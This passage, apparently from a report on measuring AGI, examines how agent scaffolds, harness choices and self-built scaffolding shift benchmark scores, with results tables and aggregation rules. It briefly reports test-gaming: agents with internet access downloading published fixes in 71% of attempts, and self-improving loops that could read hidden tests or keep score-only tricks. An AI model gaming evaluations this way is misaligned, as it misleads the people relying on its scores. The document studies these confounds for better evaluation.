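Any of these steps can determine whether the model succeeds. If the summary leaves out that only users in Tokyo see the bug, the model may spend the rest of the run looking for the wrong cause.

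Scaffolds vary a lot in how much they add to a model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three that programmers use for real work. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never summarises earlier steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and both summarise automatically. The standing instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. The scaffold resends this text at every step, so Claude Code sends 1.66 million tokens of it over 100 steps, although providers charge less for repeated text.

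### Elicitation and development sets

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators need it because a model with a low score may lack an ability, or the scaffold may have kept the model from using it. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal adapter connecting it to the test and 73.4% with a full adapter, so anyone who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated the agent.

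Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose engineers try 20 scaffolds on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. Chance alone would typically move each score by about five points in either direction, and the best of the 20 would score about 59% on average. If the engineers published that score, they would overstate the model's ability by about nine points, even though no scaffold was better than the others.

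Evaluators avoid this by choosing the scaffold on a development set and then running only that one on a separate test set. The winner in this example would score about 50% on the test set. A separate test set also helps reveal instructions that only help with particular tasks. For example, an engineer who had seen the calendar bug might add "check the time zones" to the scaffold, which would fix that bug and very few others.

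ARC Prize uses this principle to check outside entries to its leaderboard. It publishes some tasks and keeps others hidden, and it accepts a new score only if the results on the two sets are within three percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the hidden ones, so a system that does better on the public games has probably benefited from its designers having seen them.

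Designers can know what kind of tasks a test contains even when the test set is hidden. If they know that it consists of bug repairs, for example, they can build an excellent scaffold for repairing bugs.

### How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of examples. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks that involve fixing faults in real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models when all of them used SEAL.

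The gaps are even larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of bug repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for software work, but 34% in the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better, though. When the cloud company Vercel cut one of its agents from 15 tools to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

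These comparisons come from different teams with different budgets, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in Python projects, and ran each model twice in each of three scaffolds, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal scaffold never retried or compressed the context, the improved one did both, and the full one also checked every step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

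| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model scored highest with each scaffold. Switching from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5, while the models never differed by more than five points on the same scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculate that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model did, and they argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable models.

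The three models were chosen because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, which made the effect of the model small from the start. The paper acknowledges that the ratio isn't universal. The rankings are also fragile. Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold comes from one extra success in 200 attempts, and without that success, two of the six ranking reversals the paper counts would disappear.

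### Stronger models often need less help

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, their benefit should shrink as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found this pattern in the public results for SWE-bench Verified. The elaborate scaffold OpenHands scored 13.60 percentage points more than the minimal mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 5.47 points more with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the change. As a share of the tasks each model failed with mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands' lead still fell from 29% to 16%.

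They then ran ten models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek, in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. The weakest model gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Apparently a model has to be good enough to use a complicated scaffold, but the strongest models may not need one.

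More open-ended work showed nearly the opposite pattern. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, using a working copy to see how the program should behave. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. One possible reason, which Hu and colleagues mention, is that developers have trained recent models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, so the models already know how to approach a repair. If so, the human help has moved from the scaffold into the training.

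Hu and colleagues tested which parts of a scaffold help by adding them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and running two models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents with roles designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Dedicated tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Automatic compression of the context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
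| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Compression cut the text the models had to read by more than half, but probably removed requirements they needed later. The most useful single addition was helpers whose roles included comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. ProgramBench requires this match, so the addition depended more than the others on people knowing what the task would be. Helpers with general software roles, such as designing the architecture, lowered both models' scores.

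### Comparing scaffold changes with plain reruns

Most researchers run each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice, so they can't easily separate the effect of the scaffold from luck. To measure both, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ran four of the models on 445 others, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They gave the agents no internet access because, in early trials with it, Qwen and DeepSeek models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

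At the median, repeating a run on the hard tasks changed the outcome of 13% of them. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold consistently scored highest. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across the four models, although one sends the model about 20 times as much standing text as the other.

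A study that runs each scaffold only once could report a false difference between them. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With the two runs combined, no difference was significant.

Some scaffold effects were real but applied only to particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two scaffolds. A likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't ask the model to continue when its answer hits the maximum length. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Cost also depended on the combination of model and scaffold. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more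 than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Agents Fail*, that the best scaffold depends on the model and the benchmark. Their study covers four general-purpose scaffolds, four main models and six benchmarks, with 52,168 recorded runs. OpenCode came first when they combined the results across models, which fits poorly with Liu and Han's finding that no scaffold leads. But the two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, and *When Agents Fail* gave credit only for runs that ended normally and produced something to score.

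Some of the larger gaps in earlier studies are too big to be due to chance. If 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, two runs on 731 tasks would typically differ by about 1.3 points. Claude Opus 4.5's gap of 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro is far larger than that, assuming both scores cover the full set. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points in the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues also look real. But most of the ranking reversals in that experiment don't look real, because with the same 13% rate, two models' scores would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance, which is as large as most of the gaps in the table.

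A better explanation is that a bad scaffold can hurt performance much more than a good one can help. Liu and Han compared three mature products, all of which let the model read files, run commands and see the results. Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the hard set when Claude Code had no editing tools, when it had no command line, and when it was replaced with a version from a year earlier. Strong models seem to find another way to work if the scaffold allows one.

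The model matters far more when the models are not closely matched. In their first runs in Claude Code, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 11 of the 45 hard tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36. No scaffold in the study came close to making up that difference of 56 percentage points.

### Whose intelligence does the score measure?

Human-built scaffolds raise a problem of credit for anyone who uses a test as evidence of AGI:

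1. A test of general intelligence should show whether a system can work out how to do tasks that nobody prepared it for.
2. People who know what the test contains can work out part of the method in advance and build it into the scaffold.
3. The score then reflects their intelligence as well as the system's.
4. A high score therefore doesn't show that the system would do as well on tasks its designers had not foreseen.

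François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure how well a system copes with situations that neither it nor its developers have met before. A chess program can beat every human and still show little of this ability, because its developers knew the rules of chess when they wrote it. The Decoder reports that Chollet used the same idea in 2026 to defend testing models on ARC-AGI-3 without elaborate scaffolds. He said that being general means being able to solve any new task independently, rather than having specific training for many tasks.

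An extreme case supports the second and third premises. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. It asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data source, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. The scaffold retried failed requests, moved through the pages of records, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Claude and Kimi, each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

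They then left those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. The scoring had to change along with the scaffold, because the original scoring program gave an invented list of records the same mark as the correct list. The models that scored zero may have failed at copying out a long list rather than at deciding what belonged on it.

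For ordinary scaffolds, the third premise is true to varying degrees. An instruction to compare a rebuilt program with the original gives the model a method for the task, whereas a feature that saves the model's earlier reasoning adds no information about the task and would help with almost any long piece of work. Trying a scaffold on kinds of task its designers had not considered is a practical way to distinguish the two. If the improvement disappears, most of it came from the designers' knowledge of the original test.

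The argument also applies to training, which weakens the case for judging a model only by its out-of-the-box score. Developers who know the test can train a model on thousands of similar tasks so that it needs no scaffold. The Decoder notes that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from scaffolds to move into the models themselves, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's o1. Chollet's standard treats scaffolding and training the same way, because it depends on whether people foresaw the task, regardless of whether they put their knowledge of it into the scaffold or the model.

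### The rules and scores for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize currently reports two kinds of official result for ARC-AGI-3 and labels each one. The Standard harness is a minimal scaffold that is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry notes forward through a game but doesn't keep the hidden reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning by using the model developer's own memory features. Neither harness gives the model extra tools by default, and ARC Prize never turns on web search because a search could leak the hidden games.

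Its rules exclude scaffolds made for the benchmark. According to Noqta, Chollet prohibits harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which he distinguishes from general-purpose settings. People who build their own scaffolds can enter a separate contest, where the best entry this year scored 72.56%, or submit to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Community entries must be reproducible and general-purpose, but ARC Prize doesn't check most of the scores.

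The official results differ enormously between the two harnesses. Faisal gives the December 2026 scores for the two newer models in the table.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the Standard harness, at 81.2%. Gemini scores 31 points lower under the same harness. Its 97.5% was measured under different conditions, so comparing that figure with Fable's 81.2% would rank the two models in the wrong order.

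The memory features also made the reasoning effort setting matter much less. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but with the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. In the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens. Under the Standard harness, Astra probably spent much of its effort repeating earlier reasoning.

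OpenAI found in July that preserving reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled the scores of its earlier GPT-5.6 models. Tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%. On those figures, the memory features add about 16 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's, so Astra's result depended on both a better model and a harness with those features.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That seems reasonable to ask of a very capable system, but it is harsher than what was asked of the people who set the baseline. They could remember their own thinking from one move to the next, which the Standard harness prevents models from doing. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect and contains nothing about how to win the games, so its scores are better evidence of whether a model can match people on this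 test. The Standard scores are better for comparing models from different companies, because each Provider Adapter has different features.

### Users meet systems

One reply to the credit problem is that nobody uses a bare model. A company that buys a coding agent to fix its calendar doesn't care whether the good idea came from the model or from the engineer who wrote the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for products but not for comparisons between models, because a buyer who wants to put a different model into the same scaffold needs to know what each contributes.

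For definitions of AGI based on work, the reply is strong when one existing scaffold serves every job, but much weaker when each new job needs its own. If three engineers had to spend a month preparing the system for each of 1,000 occupations, the preparation would take 250 person-years. The resulting collection might be able to do all 1,000 jobs, but much of its generality would come from the engineers. The system would still fail at occupation 1,001 until they prepared it for that one too.

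People need preparation too. A new accountant gets instructions, passwords and a few weeks of help from colleagues. A fair rule could let the AI have roughly what a new employee would get, in a form it can use, and count anything beyond that as the engineers' work. Under this rule, engineers could connect the system to the company's files, but they could write a separate procedure for every type of invoice only if the company gave its human staff the same procedures.

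### There is no test without a scaffold

A more basic objection is that out-of-the-box performance doesn't exist, because every test needs some scaffold. Even the simplest scaffold involves choices that suit some models better than others. mini-SWE-agent never summarises earlier steps, so Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts at the hard tasks, compared with at most one attempt in each of the two larger scaffolds. Most of those failures were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, but another model might run out of context on tasks it could otherwise solve.

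Training makes it even harder for a scaffold to be neutral. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. A standard scaffold therefore favors models trained on a similar one.

The objection shows that an out-of-the-box score always depends partly on the scaffold, but the term can still be useful. A scaffold can be general in the sense that its designers wrote it without knowing the tasks, and evaluators can test each model in several such scaffolds to reduce the effect of any one design. If a model passes in all of them, its success is unlikely to depend on a lucky match with one scaffold, but if it passes in only one, evaluators have to name that scaffold when they report the result.

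### What evaluators should disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. They also recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds to see whether changing the scaffold changes the ranking. Liu and Han would add a repeat of the same run to show how much scores vary when nothing changes. When the scaffold makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose either giving those decisions back to the model or labelling the result as the performance of the whole system.

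These proposals would make most comparisons between agents much easier to trust. But for a claim of AGI, the card's seven headings still omit facts needed to decide how much credit the model deserves: who wrote the scaffold, how long they spent on it and what they knew about the tasks. If the card included these facts, readers could see whether engineers who had studied the test spent a month on the scaffold or a model wrote it itself.

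## Scaffolding that the system builds for itself

Self-built scaffolding means tools, notes, programs or agent teams that a system makes for itself, without a person designing them. No engineer has to study the task first, so the system seems to deserve the credit for a high score. The systems tested so far only partly fit this definition, because people still write the loop they start from, set the goal and usually provide the score.

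### Three degrees

A system can build things for a single task, keep an improved scaffold for later tasks, or train a new model to do the work.

| What the system builds | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and notes for one task | A script that makes an unusual file format readable | The task, a basic loop with a command line, and often a prompt that suggests making tools |
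| A better scaffold, kept for later tasks | An editor that changes single lines instead of rewriting whole files | A starting scaffold, practice tasks, a scoring program and a rule for keeping changes |
| A new specialised model | A small classifier for millions of product listings | The goal, the data, the hardware and usually a pretrained model to start from |

To improve its scaffold for later tasks, a system needs a scoring signal most of all, because it can't tell whether a change will help unless it tests the change on tasks that can be scored.

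### Tools made during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two pieces of text to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. The first, in the opening instructions, explains how to write a tool as a script. The second, a message after every step, prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent discards the tools it wrote when the task ends.

One task involved library records in MARC format, some of them in binary files. The agent wrote a script to print the records in readable form, then used it to examine the test files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.6% in plain mini-SWE-agent, and the average cost rose from 56 to 68 cents per task. Even if 13% of outcomes changed between identical runs, as Liu and Han found on hard tasks, chance would typically move the 4.8-point difference by only about 1.6 points.

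Much of the gain came from the human-written reminder, a question put to the model after each step. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, the model solved 62% without tool-making, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with the reminder as well. The reminder isn't specific to any task, so it doesn't raise the credit problem in the way a ready-made method would.

Weak models can't make good use of the freedom to build their own tools. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% because it often misunderstood the purpose of making tools and got stuck in a loop.

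### The improvement loop

A system that improves its scaffold for later tasks repeats a cycle like this one:

1. It runs the current scaffold on practice tasks and saves a record of each attempt.
2. A model reads the failures and proposes a change, such as a tool that replaces single lines of a file.
3. The model edits the scaffold's code.
4. A scoring program marks the new version on the practice tasks.
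5. The system keeps the change if the score rises and otherwise drops it.
6. It starts again from the version it kept.

The model's weights usually stay the same throughout, so all the improvement is in code and instructions that people can read.

In early versions of the idea, the program that did the designing was separate from the programs that did the tasks. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2024), used one program to improve others, and revised that program based on how well the improved programs performed. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2025), one agent designed others, tested them on a benchmark and used the scores in its next designs, but the designing agent never changed.

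In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent edit its own code, reasoning that a better programmer should also be better at improving itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on test results instead of proofs. Unlike step 5, it keeps every version that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one.

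The DGM chooses which version to modify next at random, with weights that favour high scores and neglected versions. If a version solves a share α of the practice tasks and already has n working offspring, its weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

A version that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four offspring. A version that solves 20% of them and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so its chance of being the next parent is about half that of the better version with four offspring.

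The starting agent had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only view or replace whole files. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked solved 51% of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed.

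| Version of the search | Best score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| Always modify the latest version | 23.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% |
| Always modify the best version | 39.7% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% |

When the unchanged starting agent remained the designer, the score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where improved agents make the next improvements, accounts for at most the other 11 points. These appear to be single runs, so the split is rough. The best agent also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose among them, so some of the gain came from using more computation.

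### Results from 2026

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the designer far more information. The designer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, can search the code, scores and full records of every earlier version. In text classification, its median version scored 50.0% with this access and 34.6% when the designer saw only the code and scores. The final scaffold averaged 48.6% on three test sets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. A typical search covers about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

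Later optimisers need fewer test runs. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reached 67.7% on the practice tasks of GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, after 391 test runs, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400.

A model can also write a scaffold that makes up for its own weakness. In one chess competition, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model write programs to check its moves and correct those programs using the game's error messages. The finished programs prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 games. With them, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

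They then had Flash write a separate program to play each of 16 single-player games without any language model. The programs averaged 0.870 out of 1, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run. But each program plays only one game, so the general ability is in the model that can write a new program for the next game.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the DGM so that the system can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes. The original DGM's instructions were written for coding. On two other tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing training rewards for a simulated robot, its median score was zero. When people rewrote the instructions for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The extended version scored 0.710 and 0.372 without that help, although its lead over the hand-customised version was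 not statistically significant. People still set the tests and the rule for choosing which version to modify.

### Training a cheaper replacement

*Agent in a Bottle*, the October 2026 test of building tools that need little compute, gives each agent an entire workload of 2.6 to 5.6 million items. These might be product listings from which the agent must extract an attribute such as the material. The agent has five million tokens, far too few to run every item through the model. It also has ten hours and one graphics chip, so it can train a small model, write a program or combine the two.

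The agent never sees correct answers, so it has no score to improve against and must find its own way to check its work, as people often do in real jobs.

The experiment ran each of ten models twice on each of three workloads. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent did clearly worse than the same model did by answering items directly. In 31 runs, the agent did worse than a fixed script, which had a cheap model label randomly chosen items until the tokens ran out and then trained a small model on those labels.

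How well a model did a task itself was a poor guide to how well it could build a system to do it. GPT 5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 out of 1 when they extracted attributes directly, but the system Terra built scored 0.405 and the one Sonnet 5 built scored 0.154. In both of its attempts, Sonnet 5 used an off-the-shelf small model without training it.

The best results came from Opus 5, whose systems scored 0.461 on the same workload for about $31. Opus 5 scored 0.483 by answering directly, but doing that for all the items would have cost about $27,900. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the failures it reports may already be out of date.

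### The case for letting the system build

The argument for including this freedom in a definition of AGI starts from how people work:

1. Skilled people organise their own work. An accountant with 100 similar tax returns to prepare may first make a checklist and a spreadsheet.
2. Nobody would say that the spreadsheet deserves the credit for her results, because she made it.
3. An AI system that makes its own tools shows the same ability.
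4. If nobody who knew the task designed those tools, the system's score reflects its own ability and not an engineer's.
5. A definition that compares machines with people should therefore let the system build its own scaffold, and credit it with the result.

The argument is convincing for tools made during a task. It is weaker for a scaffold that a system has refined on many similar tasks, even if no person helped. Chollet's standard requires unfamiliar situations, and a system that has practised on 60 bug repairs is familiar with bug repairs. Its score is evidence that it can learn a job through practice, as people do, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

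Step 4 also requires the builder to be part of the system under test. In most of Lee and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 designed scaffolds for other models. Those results come from both models working together, so attributing them only to the model doing the tasks would credit it with Opus's ideas. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) avoids this problem by training one small model both to edit the scaffold and to solve the tasks. It performed about as well as Meta-Harness on the same kind of text classification.

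### Overfitting to the score

A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep tricks that work only on the test. The DGM could have picked up such tricks, because the model that diagnosed its failures could read the benchmark's hidden tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no memorised solutions. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues ran both the search and the final test on the same 89 tasks. They checked the code for task-specific text, but this check can't rule out subtler overfitting.

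Testing on separate tasks helps, but it can miss tricks that work on both sets. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a scaffold that correctly answered all 53 mathematics questions with a particular kind of answer option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), for an overall score of 60%. A separate test set with the same quirk would show the same false gain, so evaluators also need tasks from a different source.

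The same paper separates overfitting from gains due to extra model calls, and treats any remaining gains as real improvement. This division is useful for claims about AGI. Extra calls may be legitimate, but they count against the machine's budget.

### Human-written starting code

How much credit a system deserves also depends on what it started with. Lee and colleagues began their Terminal-Bench search from two human-written scaffolds. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks, it scored 62.9% and 74.7% with these scaffolds and 76.4% with the one Meta-Harness produced. Opus 4.6 also designed the new scaffold, but the automated search added only 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks, to the score of the better human design. Another human-built agent scored 81.8%.

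The DGM's 30-point gain is better evidence of self-building because its starting agent was so simple. A useful report would therefore give the starting scaffold's score next to the final one. This comparison can still mislead when the starting score is zero. In *Hyperagents*, the first agent scored zero at predicting paper acceptances because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement came from learning to format them correctly.

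### Gains that do not transfer

If a self-built scaffold contains generally useful methods, it should also help with other models and tasks. The DGM's results were mixed. The agent it developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%, although the search had used an older model. The agent it developed on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks that the search had not used.

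A scaffold that does better on one attempt can do worse when several are allowed. Lee and colleagues' classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed one. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested another automatically optimised scaffold on three of those datasets, counting an item as solved if any of 64 attempts was right, and it scored 6 to 11 points lower than the plain scaffold. The optimised scaffold's code chose between prompts using fixed thresholds, such as whether there were at least 30 labels, which may have suited the original tasks better than the new ones.

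A procedure for improving scaffolds may transfer better than the scaffolds themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved their evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the evolved improvement procedure produced a median gain of 0.630, compared with zero for the original procedure. The gain was almost as large when they moved the evolved procedure without the rest of the agent. The evolved procedure kept a log of scores and notes on why earlier changes had failed, which would help with almost any job.

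But starting with the evolved version mainly gave agents a head start. After 200 rounds in which the procedure could keep changing, they reached 0.640, while agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

### Counting the set-up time

Building a scaffold takes time, which a definition of AGI may or may not count. Suppose a system succeeds at 40% of tasks of a certain kind, and spending 20 hours building tools raises that to 75%. Each attempt takes two hours with or without the tools.

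| Tasks that share the tools | Building time per task | Total time per task | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools built | 0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 29.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

If experts succeed 60% of the time and the limit is eight hours per task, the system fails when it is given a single task, because it doesn't have time to build its tools. When it is given 100 tasks, it passes, because building the tools adds an average of only 0.2 hours to each. Building them saves time overall if there are at least 12 tasks. But even in a batch of 100, the first result takes 22 hours, so the average doesn't help a customer who needs one answer today.

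The same calculation works for money. The DGM's $22,000 cost comes to $44 per task over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but would come to 22 cents per task over 100,000 tasks. In *Agent in a Bottle*, answering directly with Opus 5 would cost about 0.6 cents per listing, so a $31 system that costs almost nothing to run pays for itself after about 5,400 of the 4.8 million listings.

A fair comparison would give the experts the same batch of tasks and let them prepare too, since 20 hours of writing their own scripts might raise their success rate. Both the experts and the agents should also be told how large the batch is. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* had access to their whole workload from the start, but a system that receives tasks one at a time has to estimate whether enough similar ones will follow to justify building scaffolding.

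## Turning an uneven profile into one verdict

Even after evaluators set the time limits, tools and scaffold, they get a separate score for each kind of task, and current systems' scores differ enormously between tasks. A system has a spiky profile, which many people call "jagged", if its abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a "jagged frontier" to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. A definition of AGI needs an aggregation rule to turn such a profile into one verdict.

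### Most tasks, virtually all tasks, every task

Suppose a system scores 95% in eight areas of work, 40% at visual tasks and 5% at remembering things from one week to the next. All ten areas are equally common, and the pass mark in each is 90%. The system passes in eight, so it is AGI if the definition requires most areas but not if it requires all of them. If the definition requires "virtually all", the system probably fails. If engineers fixed its vision, it would pass in nine, and the verdict would depend on whether "virtually all" means 90% or 95%.

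Majumdar offers a way to replace these words with a number. Besides the average over tasks, he defines a measure that leaves out a system's worst results. It is the highest score that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks. If every task in an area gets that area's score, the example system reaches 95% with δ at 20%, 40% with δ at 10%, and 5% with δ at zero. Anyone who uses this measure has to state how many failures are acceptable, but the measure doesn't reflect how bad they are. With δ at 20%, the system would still get 95% even if both of its weak areas fell to zero.

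### One profile, four rules

The table applies four rules to one system and to two improved versions of it. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which for the original system is (0.95^8 × 0.40 × 0.05)^(1/10), or about 65%.

| Rule | Original system | Memory raised from 5% to 25% | Eight strong areas raised from 95% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
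| Geometric mean | 65% | 76% | 68% |
| Minimum | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Share of areas above 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the threshold for AGI is 80%, the original system passes under the average and the share of areas, but fails under the other two rules. The best way to improve the score also depends on the rule. A developer should perfect the strong areas to raise the average, but work on memory to raise the geometric mean.

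Which rule makes sense depends on how the work combines abilities. Suppose each score is the chance of getting one step right. If every task needs only one area, the system succeeds at 80.5% of tasks, which is its average score. If every task needs one step from each of the ten areas, and one mistake ruins it, the system succeeds 1.3% of the time. A system scoring 65% in all ten areas would do equally well, so the geometric mean, 65%, better summarizes performance on this kind of work. Most jobs are somewhere in between, because people can often redo a failed step or avoid it.

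All four results also depend on how the areas are divided. If the evaluators had treated vision and memory as one area with a score of 22.5%, the average would be 87% and the geometric mean 81%. The system would now pass under both.

### The AGI score of Hendrycks and his co-authors

*A Definition of AGI* takes the plain average of scores in ten areas. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on which mental abilities correlate in people. Each area counts for 10% of the total, and a total of 100% means AGI.

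| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

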